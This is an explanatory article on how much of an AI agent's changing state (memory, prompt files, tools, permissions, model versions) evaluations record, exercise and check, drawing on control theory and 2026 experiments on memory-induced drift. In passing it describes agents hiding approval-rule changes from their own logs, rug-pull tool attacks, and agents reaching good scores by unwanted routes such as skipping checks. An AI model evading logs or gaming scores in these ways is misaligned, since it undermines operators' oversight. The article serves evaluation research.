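# How much of an AI agent's internal state do evaluations cover?

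## What is an AI agent's state, and what does it mean to cover it?

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and reacting to the results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search the literature. Developers evaluate an agent by running it on a fixed set of tasks, called an evaluation suite, and scoring the outcome. The score applies to the agent as it was during the test. Afterwards its memory fills up, someone edits its instructions, and a supplier changes one of its tools, so the agent in use a month later differs slightly from the one that was tested.

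An AI agent's state is everything that can change between two moments of its use and can alter what it does next. Any given evaluation covers only some of that state.

### From model to agent

A language model takes in text and outputs text. It retains nothing between calls, so any continuity an agent has comes from software that feeds earlier text back into the model's next input. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the simplest such software as a loop that sends the model a prompt, carries out the action specified in the model's output, observes the result and calls the model again. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, working on a failing test. The model outputs a request to run the test, and the software runs it and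 appends the error message to the conversation. The model then requests the relevant files, proposes an edit and requests another test run. Each call includes the whole conversation so far, from the standing instructions to the latest output.

The software that does all this is called the harness. Gertler and colleagues define it as the layer between the model and its environment, which excludes the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and whatever the agent works on, such as a codebase. They divide the harness into eight functions: planning, context and memory, interfaces to tools, standing instructions, sandboxing (technical limits on which files and networks the agent can reach), permissions, checks and logs, and a runtime that handles retries and time limits. They based the division on evidence from coding agents and call its use elsewhere a hypothesis.

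A model's name is therefore not enough to identify what was tested. Gertler and colleagues report that, on 169 software tasks that left the model little room for context, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the model unchanged. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found large gains where context was scarce, but nearly equal results on two benchmarks where it was plentiful.

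The same dependence explains how an agent can get worse within a month while its model stays the same. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which reduced how long the model worked before answering. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. On 16 April the company capped the length of answers by adding a line to the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions. It had reversed or repaired all three changes by 20 April, and someone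 using Opus 4.6 would have seen the same model name throughout.

In a less dramatic but controlled example, Ben Sghaier and colleagues held the model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 bug-fixing tasks. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, but they used nearly twice as many tokens (the word fragments in which providers bill) and tool calls. With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points in the solve rate. There is less doubt about how often harnesses change, since the five in the study averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week.

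### The state variables

A state variable is a part of the agent's state that can be changed separately from the rest. Nine state variables recur across agents, though not every agent has all nine.

| State variable | Who changes it | How often | Can one read it? | Can one undo a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and self-description files | Vendor, operator, user; some agents edit their own | Seldom for most files, often for a minority | Yes, except a vendor's unpublished part | Yes, by restoring the old text |
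| Tools | Operator; outside suppliers | With releases, or without notice | The list and descriptions; often not the code behind them | Only if the supplier still offers the old version |
| Skills | Maintainers, and increasingly agents | A few revisions in a file's life | Yes | Yes, from version history |
| Memory store | The agent, during use | Up to every session | The contents, but hardly their influence | Entries yes, their after-effects no |
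| Compaction summaries | Harness and model, automatically | Whenever the context fills | If the harness saves them | Only if the harness kept the full history |
| Retrieval index | Operator, or software that adds documents | Whenever the documents change | The entries; the ranking only by running a query | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Permissions | User, operator, administrator | At any moment | Yes | The rule yes, acts already done under it no |
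| Model version | Provider | Weeks to months | Usually just a name | While the provider still serves the old one |
| Weights or adapters | Whoever trains them; in rare designs the agent | Rare in deployed agents | As numbers without evident meaning | Yes, from a saved copy |

Prompt files are plain text that the harness places in the model's input. Coding agents take a project's conventions from files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and other agents have a file that describes their character and role. Studies differ on how often people edit these files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that developers had modified 67% of Claude Code's instruction files in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files and found that the median file had a single commit and only about a tenth had six or more. The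 two studies probably sampled different kinds of repositories and files. Together, the results suggest that many agents run for months on unchanged instructions, while some have instructions that change constantly.

A tool is an action, such as searching, reading a file or making a payment, that the harness offers the model under a name and a written description. Many tools run on somebody else's server, so their behaviour can change without any edit on the agent's side. Gertler and colleagues describe how this is exploited in a rug-pull attack, in which a tool changes after the customer has vetted it but is still trusted.

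Skills are written procedures, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task calls for them. Until then, the harness shows the model only each skill's name and description. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, traced the version histories of 7,959 skill files and found that at least 40% had been revised. The true share may be higher, because they counted files as unrevised if they could not copy the repository in time. Most revisions (55%) changed a rule or a procedure, and over a third of the commits behind them carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot. Adding a rule raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points across 16 open-weight models, measured on single answers to requests that needed the rule. When four agents in a sandbox had to decide whether to open the skill, about half of the gain in required actions remained. An edit to a skill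 file changes the agent only in sessions that load the file.

The memory store differs from the rest of the state because the agent writes to it as it works, so changes don't go through a release and usually nobody reviews them. It may hold records of past conversations, facts about users, their preferences, and lessons from earlier tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on such state, points out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. Deleting a note may not remove its influence, since other notes may derive from it. Rollback, which repairs the effects a bad record has already had, was the rarest operation in the works the survey coded.

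A retrieval index is the search structure that selects a few items from the agent's memory, or from a collection of documents, for the model's input. Ding and colleagues exclude an index over a fixed, read-only collection from persistent agent state because the agent does not own it. The wider definition of agent state has to include it, because an operator who adds a document or changes the ranking alters what the agent does next.

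Compaction replaces a long conversation history with a shorter summary so that it fits into the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Harnesses do this automatically, often several times in a long task, and whatever the summary omits is lost for the rest of the run unless the harness kept a full copy. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), models rewrote their own harness over several rounds. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, kept shortening the retained history, which it took to be full of useless repetition. The runs had in fact grown longer because compaction was deleting information the model needed. In tasks with a user, compaction also deleted the user's requests, and the model inspected its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out.

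Permissions determine which actions the agent may take on its own, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. They are easy to read, but people can forget they exist. A stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey by Ding and colleagues address who authorised a piece of state to influence an action.

The last parts of an agent's state are the model version and the weights. Most operators rent a model from a provider and know it by a name, but the provider can change the version or settings behind that name. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) opens with a hypothetical example of this risk, in which an agent routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider updates the model without notice. Operators can also train a model further, or train an adapter, which is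 a small set of weights added to the original ones. A few experimental agents train themselves in these ways on data from their own activity.

### What lasts, what passes, and what lies outside

Some of this state survives the end of a task and some does not. Ding and colleagues call an agent episodic if it resets after each task, so a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough reason to trust it. They are not enough when state persists, because what happened in earlier tasks can influence or even authorise a later action. Prompt files, skills, memory, the retrieval index, permissions and the model version normally persist. The conversation history, the current plan and compaction summaries normally last only for the task, but they can outlast it. A user who resumes yesterday's session brings back yesterday's summary, and an agent that copies a sentence from a summary into its memory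 makes that sentence persistent.

The innermost part of an agent's state is its neural activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between its input and each word of output. For a given set of weights, they are determined by the text the model has processed so far. The provider may cache some of them to save computing time, but they carry no information from one call to the next that isn't also in the text. They are the shortest-lived kind of within-task state, and an operator who rents the model cannot access them.

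Environment state is the condition of the world the agent acts on, such as a customer database, a codebase or a bank account. An agent that pays a refund changes its environment but perhaps not its own state. Ding and colleagues treat such effects as external, but require them to be traceable to the internal record that authorised them. An item's role distinguishes agent state from environment state better than its location does. For example, a coding agent's instruction file is often stored in the repository the agent edits, but editing that file changes the agent itself, while editing a function in the same repository changes its environment.

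### A refund agent with eight state variables

For example, an online shop might run an agent that handles refunds. Its prompt file contains the refund policy, which allows a full refund within 30 days of delivery. It has four tools, which let it look up an order, pay a refund, write to the customer, and pass the case to a person. Two skills set out the procedures for damaged goods and for lost parcels. The agent keeps notes on customers and past cases in its memory. The harness writes compaction summaries when a conversation grows too long. The agent uses a retrieval index to search the shop's help pages. An outside provider serves the model version. The agent's permissions allow refunds of up to 100 dollars without a person's approval.

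That makes eight variables. The shop has no adapter of its own, and we assume its harness stays at one release to keep the example small. Orders and payments are environment state. Over a month, the staff may edit the prompt file once or not at all. Meanwhile, the agent writes notes after every conversation, a colleague in another department adds a help page, and the provider moves the model's name to a new version, all without anyone at the shop deciding to change the agent.

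### A notation for state and observation

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, a framework paper of April 2026 with a revision in May, puts this into two short formulas:

$$x_{t+1} = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t), \qquad y_t = O(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the full state of the agent at time $t$, $u_t$ is the task it receives, $e_t$ is feedback from the environment or the running software, and $a_t$ is the action it takes. The update rule $M$ turns these into the next state. For the refund agent, one update might take in a complaint about a broken lamp ($u_t$), the payment system's reply ($e_t$) and the refund itself ($a_t$), and add a note to the agent's memory. An operator's edit or a provider's new model also has to enter through $e_t$, since the agent causes neither. A new harness release replaces part of $M$ itself.

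The second formula matters more for evaluation. The observation map $O$ takes the full state and returns $y_t$, the part that outsiders can see, which may consist of visible files, logs and behaviour. If the shop logs only the prompt file and the model's name, two refund agents that share both yield the same $y_t$, even if their memories are quite different. Tallam defines drift in the same terms. Total drift $D$ is a weighted sum of how far each layer of the state has moved between two moments, and observable drift $D_{\text{obs}}$ is the distance between the two observations. The problem arises when $D$ grows much faster than $D_{\text{obs}}$. $D$ is more useful for describing this problem than for measuring it, because the weights in the sum are a matter of judgement and a distance between two memory stores has no common unit with a distance between two sets of model weights.

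The state $x_t$ has five layers in this scheme:

1. Pretraining, the basic training on large amounts of text.
2. Post-training alignment, the later training that shapes habits such as when to refuse.
3. Self-narrative, meaning character files and role prompts.
4. Memory, including the rules for what to store and retrieve.
5. Weight modification during use, by further training or adapters.

Observers know the first two only through behaviour. Tallam rates observability as high for self-narrative, medium for memory and very low for weight changes. A change can be harder to undo than to see. In a small experiment Tallam reports, restoring an agent's old self-description did not bring back its old behaviour.

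Each layer also gets a score for how hard it is to govern. The score is the product of the layer's rate of change, its influence on later behaviour and its irreversibility, divided by its observability (plus a small constant). Memory scores 0.61, weights and adapters 0.90, and self-narrative 0.02. These numbers are illustrative. Tallam calls the inputs heuristic, and changing them can change the scores considerably. For example, setting the reversibility of memory at 0.9 instead of 0.35 would cut its score to 0.09, and an operator with daily backups of the memory store might well argue for the higher value.

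The layers are also too coarse for an operator's needs. The refund agent's prompt file fits the third layer and its memory fits the fourth, but the provider's model version spans the first two. Tallam treats pretraining as effectively fixed for the agent and post-training alignment as an initial condition, but a provider can replace both at once by serving a new version. No layer covers tools or permissions. However, the formulas don't depend on there being five layers, so $x_t$ can instead represent the refund agent's eight variables.

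### Recorded, exercised, checked

An evaluation can cover a state variable at three levels. The variable is recorded if a log holds the value it had during the run. It is exercised if the tests run with different values of it. It is checked if a scoring rule depends on it, so that some change in the variable would change a score.

The difference between the last two comes from ordinary software testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of tests for agent harnesses, uses both classical measures. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. The mutation score is the share of deliberately planted faults that make at least one test fail. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if it doesn't check the line's result.

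The refund agent's memory can reach one level of coverage without reaching the next. Suppose the shop saves a copy of the memory store after every conversation, but the suite starts each test with an empty store. Memory is then recorded but not exercised, and a bad note can stay in the copies for weeks while every test passes. If the shop next runs the suite with two stores taken from real use, one from March and one from April, memory is exercised. It is still not checked, because the scoring rule only compares the sum paid with the sum due, and every test customer has a valid claim. A note that a certain customer never needs to send a photo leads the agent to skip the request for evidence, but the agent still pays the correct amount, so the score doesn't change. Memory is checked once the shop adds a test customer whose claim a photo would refute, or a rule that scores whether the agent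 asked for evidence.

Two of the faults in Claude Code fall on different sides of this distinction. The first was a new line in the prompt that capped the length of answers. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, and no score fell in the evaluations it ran. Those evaluations used the prompt with the new line, but none of their scores depended on it. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a drop of 3%. The second fault, the lost reasoning history, arose only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The bug passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. A suite made up of fresh sessions would never trigger it, however strict the scoring.

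Recording is patchy in practice, although it sounds like the easy level. Gertler and colleagues propose that every run should leave a copy of the starting configuration, a list of material changes during the run, and a copy of the final configuration. According to their worked entry for Claude Code, which they compiled from public documentation, the product outputs none of these records directly, although session logs and file histories allow a partial reconstruction. They add that an agent able to switch off an approval rule could also omit that change from a log it writes itself, so the record has to be kept where the agent can't alter it.

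A variable can reach one level of coverage without reaching the one before it. Suppose the provider replaces the model between two runs of the refund agent's suite, the score falls, and the shop has logged only the model's name, which did not change. The second run exercised the new model version, though nobody intended it to. The version may have been checked as well, because the score fell. But it was not recorded, so the staff cannot tell which of eight variables lowered the score.

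## Can tests of behaviour reveal a change in state that nobody records?

When the provider replaced the refund agent's model, the score fell, so the shop knew something had changed. But an unrecorded change often leaves every score unchanged. Tests of behaviour can reveal such a change only if they both exercise and check the altered variable. Engineers and mathematicians worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, for machines far simpler than AI agents.

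### Drift that leaves the observations unchanged

Written out for two moments $t_0$ and $t_1$, the total and observable drift that Tallam defines are

$$D(t_0,t_1)=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\, d_\ell\big(z^{(\ell)}_{t_0},\,z^{(\ell)}_{t_1}\big), \qquad D_{\text{obs}}(t_0,t_1)=d_O\big(O(x_{t_0}),\,O(x_{t_1})\big)$$

Here $z^{(\ell)}_t$ is the part of $x_t$ that belongs to layer $\ell$, $d_\ell$ and $d_O$ are distance measures, and $\alpha_\ell$ is a weight for how much the layer matters for safety.

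Suppose the shop still logs only the prompt file and the model's name, and neither changes in April or May. The agent adds 400 notes to its memory in April and another 300 in May, and nothing else in its state changes. If the shop counts each added note as one unit of distance and gives memory a weight of 0.01, $D$ is 4 at the end of April and 7 at the end of May. $D_{\text{obs}}$ is zero both times because $O$ returns the same file and name. A finer distance measure would not help, since identical observations are at distance zero under any measure. To detect the change, the shop has to widen $O$, for instance by saving the memory store or including the agent's test results.

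A large $D$ is not necessarily bad. Four hundred notes about customers' preferred languages may be harmless, while one note that exempts a customer from sending photos may cost the shop money, yet it adds only 0.01 to $D$. So it matters whether test results, once included in $O$, would reflect the harmful note.

### Inferring a hidden variable from outputs

In control theory, the study of how to steer machines and processes, a system is observable if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept, and his paper *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) defines a system's state as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past will affect its future. Roughly, a variable is unobservable if it affects neither the outputs nor any other variable that affects them.

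A system with two variables is enough to see how the inference works. Let $a_t$ be the number of damage claims per hundred that the refund agent pays in week $t$ without asking for a photo. Let $b_t$ be the weekly rise in that number, caused by notes in the agent's memory. The rise is constant, and the shop observes only $a$:

$$a_{t+1}=a_t+b_t, \qquad b_{t+1}=b_t, \qquad y_t=a_t$$

If the shop counts 10 such claims in the first week, $b$ could be anything, because an agent with $b=0$ and an agent with $b=3$ would both produce that count. If the shop counts 13 in the second week, it can infer that $b$ must be 3 without ever observing it, and can predict a count of 16 for the third week.

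The general method puts the same reasoning into matrices. Write the state as a column $x_t=(a_t,b_t)$, so that $x_{t+1}=Ax_t$ and $y_t=Cx_t$. The first two observations are then

$$\begin{bmatrix}y_0\\y_1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}C\\CA\end{bmatrix}x_0=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}a_0\\b_0\end{bmatrix}, \qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix}, \quad C=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

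The matrix with rows $[1\ 0]$ and $[1\ 1]$ is the observability matrix. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is 2, which equals the number of unknowns, so the two equations have exactly one solution. *Kalman canonical form*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Lall, shows that a system with $n$ state variables is observable if the matrix with rows $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ has rank $n$. If $b$ had no effect on $a$, the second row would be $[1\ 0]$ again, the rank would stay at 1, and observing more weeks would never reveal $b$.

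Real counts are noisy. With 100 claims a week, a rise from 10 to 13 could easily be chance, so the shop would need many more claims or several more weeks to estimate $b$.

### What a reset discards

Most of the information about $b$ lies in the change from one week to the next, and a suite that resets the agent before every task loses it. If the harness restores the same saved copy each time, every run produces $y=a_0$. Two hundred runs then give a matrix with two hundred copies of the row $[1\ 0]$, which still has rank 1. Averaging the runs reduces the noise in the estimate of $a_0$ but adds no information about $b$. If the harness starts from an empty memory instead, both variables are zero at the start of every test, whatever their values in the deployed agent.

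Kalman analysed almost the same situation in linear systems, which engineers of the time often described by their response to a short pulse applied at rest. His main theorem is that such measurements identify only the part of a system that is both controllable (inputs can influence it) and observable (outputs reflect it). The variable $b$ is observable but not controllable, since no input changes it. It therefore stays at zero in every test that begins at rest, although it would be visible within two weeks in a system already running. Tests miss a refund agent's memory in the same way if the suite starts with an empty store and no test task writes to it.

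Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, pointed to numerous inaccurate analyses of system stability and attributed them to input-output descriptions that left out part of the system's motion.

These theorems cover linear systems, and an agent built on a language model is not linear. Kalman remarked in 1963 that nothing was known about the nonlinear case. In a linear system, an engineer can subtract the effect of a known input, so the choice of input does not affect whether two states can be told apart. When testing an agent, the choice of input can determine whether two states can be told apart. For example, two refund agents with different memories may respond identically to a question about delivery times but differently to a claim for a broken lamp.

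Edward Moore studied the problem in 1956 for machines with a finite number of states. *Automata*, a later account of his work, describes his example of a machine in which each pair of states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment can distinguish all the states. Starting with input 1 makes it impossible to tell states 1 and 2 apart, and starting with input 0 does the same for states 1 and 3. An experimenter can get around this by taking several copies of the machine in the same starting state and trying a different input on each.

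Much of an agent's state is easy to copy, although a model version that only the provider holds is harder to keep. The shop can save the deployed agent's memory store, prompt and skills on a given day and start many test sequences from that copy. Restoring state between sequences is then useful, provided that the copy comes from deployment and each sequence runs for several tasks without a reset.

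### Hidden prompts in language models

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied observability to language models, taking the state to be the text in the model's context. If the model receives no further input, an observer can always reconstruct that state eventually, because the model's own visible output comes to fill the whole context.

The argument fails when the model has a prompt that the user cannot see. Liu and colleagues tested 100 hidden single-token prompts on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two small models that were already old. They gave the models ordinary sentences as user input and compared up to 100 tokens of output. Up to 35% of the hidden prompts produced identical output from GPT-2, and up to 20% did so with LLaMA-2. In another experiment, they hid the setting of a simple memory that fed part of the model's last internal result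 back into its input. The largest group of indistinguishable cases then made up about 80% of the total for GPT-2 and 30% for LLaMA-2.

When Liu and colleagues searched mathematically for the user input that would best separate 1,000 hidden prompts in GPT-2, the largest indistinguishable group shrank to about 1%, though some prompts still could not be told apart. The input consisted of vectors of numbers that need not correspond to any words, so a tester could not simply type it into a chat window.

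The percentages are probably a poor guide to today's agents. One token is a very small difference, whereas a real memory store holds whole sentences that often change the output. The models also always chose the most likely next token, but many agents choose partly at random, so a tester has to repeat a question to distinguish a change in state from ordinary variation. The finding that detection depends on the question applies more generally. Agents in different states can give identical answers to one set of questions, and a different question may reveal the difference.

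### The chance of missing a conditional change

Many changes in state affect behaviour only under some condition, such as a claim above a certain amount from a customer about whom the agent has a note. Suppose a fraction $q$ of test cases meets the condition and every such case reveals the change. One randomly chosen case then misses it with probability $1-q$. If the cases are independent, the probabilities multiply, and $n$ cases all miss it with probability

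$$P(\text{miss})=(1-q)^n$$

| Share of test cases that meet the condition | Chance that 200 cases miss the change | Cases needed to bring that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 82% | 2,995 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

A suite of 200 cases is a reasonable size for a shop. It will probably catch a change that affects one case in a hundred but miss one that affects one in a thousand. If the same share holds in deployment and the shop handles 10,000 conversations a month, the rarer change will affect about ten customers a month while the suite still passes.

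The formula's two assumptions can make a miss look less likely than it is. It assumes that a case meeting the condition always reveals the change. If such a case reveals it only half the time, because the agent's behaviour varies or the scoring is loose, this halves the effective $q$, and the chance of a miss at $q=1\%$ rises from 13% to 37%. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. If the 200 cases are variations on 20 templates, and the ten versions of each template either all meet the condition or all fail to, the suite has only 20 independent chances to meet it. The chance of a miss at $q=1\%$ is then 82%. Running the same cases again helps when the agent's behaviour is random, but it doesn't test any new conditions.

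The last row of the table applies when every test starts with an empty memory and the change depends on memory. Even if the condition for the change held in a third of real conversations, the suite would miss the change every time. Adding cases costs money without making detection more likely. Loading the deployed memory store can help, but only if the test customers resemble those described in its notes. An invented customer with no history would leave $q$ close to zero.

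A clean result on 200 cases is evidence that the share of revealing cases is below about 1.5%, because with a higher share the suite would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one. This bound applies only to conversations like those in the suite, started in the same states. The share of deployment outside those states is a separate quantity, which some researchers estimate as blind-spot mass.

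### Is behaviour all that matters?

Many evaluators would say that none of this is a reason to record state, because customers care about what the agent does and not about its notes. They would argue that a hidden variable that never affects behaviour is harmless, and that a good enough test will reveal one that does. Control theory partly supports this, since a variable that is unobservable in Kalman's sense has no influence on the outputs. Reading the state also has limits, because a reviewer who has read every note in a memory store still may not know which will affect the next decision.

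The objection is correct if the tests sample the states the agent encounters in deployment and the scores cover everything that matters. Suppose the shop draws 200 of last week's conversations at random and reruns each with the memory, tools and permissions the agent had at the time. If the agent mishandles ten, the shop can estimate an error rate of 5%, give or take about three percentage points, without knowing which variable caused the errors. But the shop can rerun those conversations only if someone saved the state. It could avoid the need for saved state by scoring a random sample of live conversations, but it would then find faults only after customers had encountered them.

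Even a perfectly representative sample of behaviour describes only the week it came from. In the worked case, the agents with $b=0$ and $b=3$ behave identically in the first week, so every test of that week's behaviour gives them the same score. Ten weeks later, one still pays 10 claims per hundred without a photo and the other pays 40. Kalman defines state as what one needs to know to predict the future, so two agents can behave the same now and still differ in state.

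The objection can also fail because of what the tests score. An agent may get a good result in a way its owner would reject, and a test suite that records only the result will pass the agent.

### Good results by another route

Two simulation papers on pricing agents examine this failure. In *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulate two hotels that each have 100 rooms to sell over 30 days, at one of seven prices between 100 and 220. Hotel A is a learning agent. Hotel B sets its price by a fixed rule based on the day, the market and how many rooms it has left. Hotel A cannot see how many rooms Hotel B has left. The main score is revenue per available room, which is the share of rooms sold multiplied by the average price.

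One version of the agent, trained on revenue alone, earned about 104 per available room, nearly as much as the rule-based hotel, which earned about 108 in the paper's main run. The agent sold about 95% of its rooms at an average price of 109, while the rule-based hotel sold 77% at 141. An owner who looked only at revenue per available room would miss that the agent had learned to fill the hotel at low prices, with none of the restraint that the fixed rule was meant to teach it.

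In a companion paper of the same month, *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested how much of the difficulty came from the hidden inventory. They trained a program to predict Hotel B's price from what Hotel A could see, and it was right 76.9% of the time. When they added the number of rooms Hotel B had left, accuracy rose to 95.5%. The same visible situation could call for a price of 120, 140 or 160, depending on that hidden number. An agent that always copies the most likely price therefore overuses common prices and underuses rare ones.

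The hotel results in the companion paper are weaker evidence against headline scores than its title suggests. Its standard agent trained on revenue alone earned 93.6 per room against the rival's 106.9, so revenue would have shown the problem. A second simulation, in which agents bid for advertising space, gives clearer evidence. An expert bidder paced its spending according to the remaining budget, and an imitator that could not see the budget always made the expert's most likely bid. The imitator achieved a value of 0.475 per step, against 0.482 for the expert. But it placed 60% of its bids at the middle level, compared with the expert's 43%, and hardly ever used the lowest level, which accounted for 12% of the expert's bids. It would have needed to move about 18% of its bids to another level to match the expert's distribution. A different imitator, which varied its bids in the expert's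 proportions, matched the distribution almost exactly but scored 0.467, so ranking the two imitators by value alone would favour the less faithful one.

Both simulators are synthetic, neither uses a language model, and the rival hotel never adapts. The agent could not see the hidden variable, but the researchers could read it at any time. A defender of behaviour-only testing can reasonably reply that prices and bids are behaviour too, so the shop should score them as well as the result. This widens $O$ from revenue to the whole distribution of prices, and $D_{\text{obs}}$ becomes large where it had been small. Zhu and Chang recommend a similar standard, which requires a small gap in the result and a small distance between distributions of prices, sales and other variables, both overall and within chosen groups of states.

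Test results are hard to group by internal state if nobody recorded that state. Zhu and Chang trained another agent to price without seeing its rival's prices, and its overall price distribution was very close to Hotel B's, at a distance of 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 2. Early in the selling period, when the agent had few rooms left, the distance was 0.064, nearly three times as large. They could find this larger difference because the simulator logged how many rooms were left at every step. A shop that never logged the contents of its refund agent's memory could not split its test results that way, even if the sample already included every conversation it needed.

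## What evidence is there that agents drift through state their evaluations miss?

Evidence about real language-model agents comes mostly from experiments in which researchers deliberately change one state variable and compare the agent's behaviour before and after. Several of these experiments found large changes in behaviour that ordinary checks, such as comparing prompt files or scoring the finished task, would miss. The experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens in deployed agents, and observations of those agents over months are scarce.

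### Restoring the prompt file after memory has changed

Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original prompt file repairs its behavior after the agent has stored memories under an edited version. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Its original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and the edited one called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. In the memory phase, simulated users repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence, and the agent's software selected which of these interactions to keep. Tallam then gave the agent five workplace decisions, such as how to handle a suspicious payment or whether to roll out a security patch based on incomplete data. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers.

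| Condition | Strength of the decisive trait | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with the current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the shift that survived the repair is

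$$\hat H=\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68$$

Only the memory store still differed from the baseline. An operator who compared the prompt file with the approved copy would have found them identical. If a suite had started every test with an empty memory, it would have reproduced the first row of the table, and the agent would have passed.

The 0.68 figure is weakly supported because it rests on five tasks and one judge from the same model family as the agent. The memories recorded users asking for speed, so an agent that kept answering quickly may simply have been using its memory as intended. Tallam did not give the same user feedback to an agent that kept its original self-description throughout, so we cannot tell how much the temporary edit affected what the memory came to hold. The experiment does show that an agent can behave quite differently from the approved version even when its prompt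 file is the approved one.

In April 2026 Tallam ran a pilot for a larger study, collecting 240 answers from two models (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) on ten tasks, with three random seeds and the same four conditions. Tallam measured how far each answer was from the baseline agent's answer to the same task without using a judge model, mainly by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). The ratio of the restored agent's distance from the baseline to that of the edited agent with memory averaged 0.784 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku. A second measure, which counted changed characters, gave ratios of 0.917 and 0.954, but it partly reflects differences in length. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at baseline and 575 after the restoration.

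These ratios cannot show that memory was the cause, as Tallam acknowledges, even though they look like a replication. The pilot has no condition that restores the prompt and also clears the memory. Its memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks, and perhaps any extra text in the context would have moved the answers as much. The raw distances do not rule this out. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent with the restored prompt and its memory intact was 0.149 from the baseline, about as far as an agent with the edited prompt and no memory (0.153). On Claude Haiku, the restored agent was further from the baseline than the edited one (0.145 against 0.130).

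The larger study is meant to settle this with 2,700 answers from three models. It adds one condition that clears the memory and another that replaces it with irrelevant filler of equal length. The filler condition is probably more informative, because an agent with its original prompt and an empty memory gives the model exactly the same input as the baseline. The May 2026 version of the paper reports no results from this study, so the claim that memory preserves behaviour after a prompt is restored is still based on the first experiment's five tasks.

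### Personal memories that change tool settings

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment that included the control the pilot lacked. They tested whether memories of a user's private life alter an agent's actions on work tasks. In one scenario, the memory store records that the user skims novels, and the user then asks for a large merge of a product catalogue. The merging tool offers quick or comprehensive validation of the data, and the user's reading habits are no reason to skip the comprehensive check.

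The researchers built 105 such scenarios from five traits, including impatience and thrift, and seven professional fields. They ran each scenario five times with no memory, with neutral memories, and with five or six memories that reflected the trait. For each run they computed a degradation rate, the share of a tool's critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. Across eight models, the average rates ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The low rates with neutral memories rule out that any added text would have had the same effect.

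Only the contents of the memory store differed between these conditions. A check that the agent chose the right tool and filled in permitted values would pass all of these calls, since "quick" is a permitted value. A suite that tests the agent with an empty memory would also miss the drift, even if it scored the agent's choice of setting.

The rates describe a worst case, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the scenarios and revised them over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. The researchers kept the most effective attempt if it passed human review. Many memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers gave each scenario the memories from another scenario with the same trait, so that no words overlapped, the excess over the neutral rate fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. Shared vocabulary therefore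 accounts for over half of the effect in GPT-5.4.

Real tools have settings of this kind too. Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan 6,062 tools from a public registry, and it flagged 608 as susceptible. They then tried to provoke drift in GPT-5.2 with 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, using the same method of repeated revision. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and three of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made public a code repository that should have stayed private. The audit shows that a determined tester can find such cases, but not how often an ordinary user's memories would cause one.

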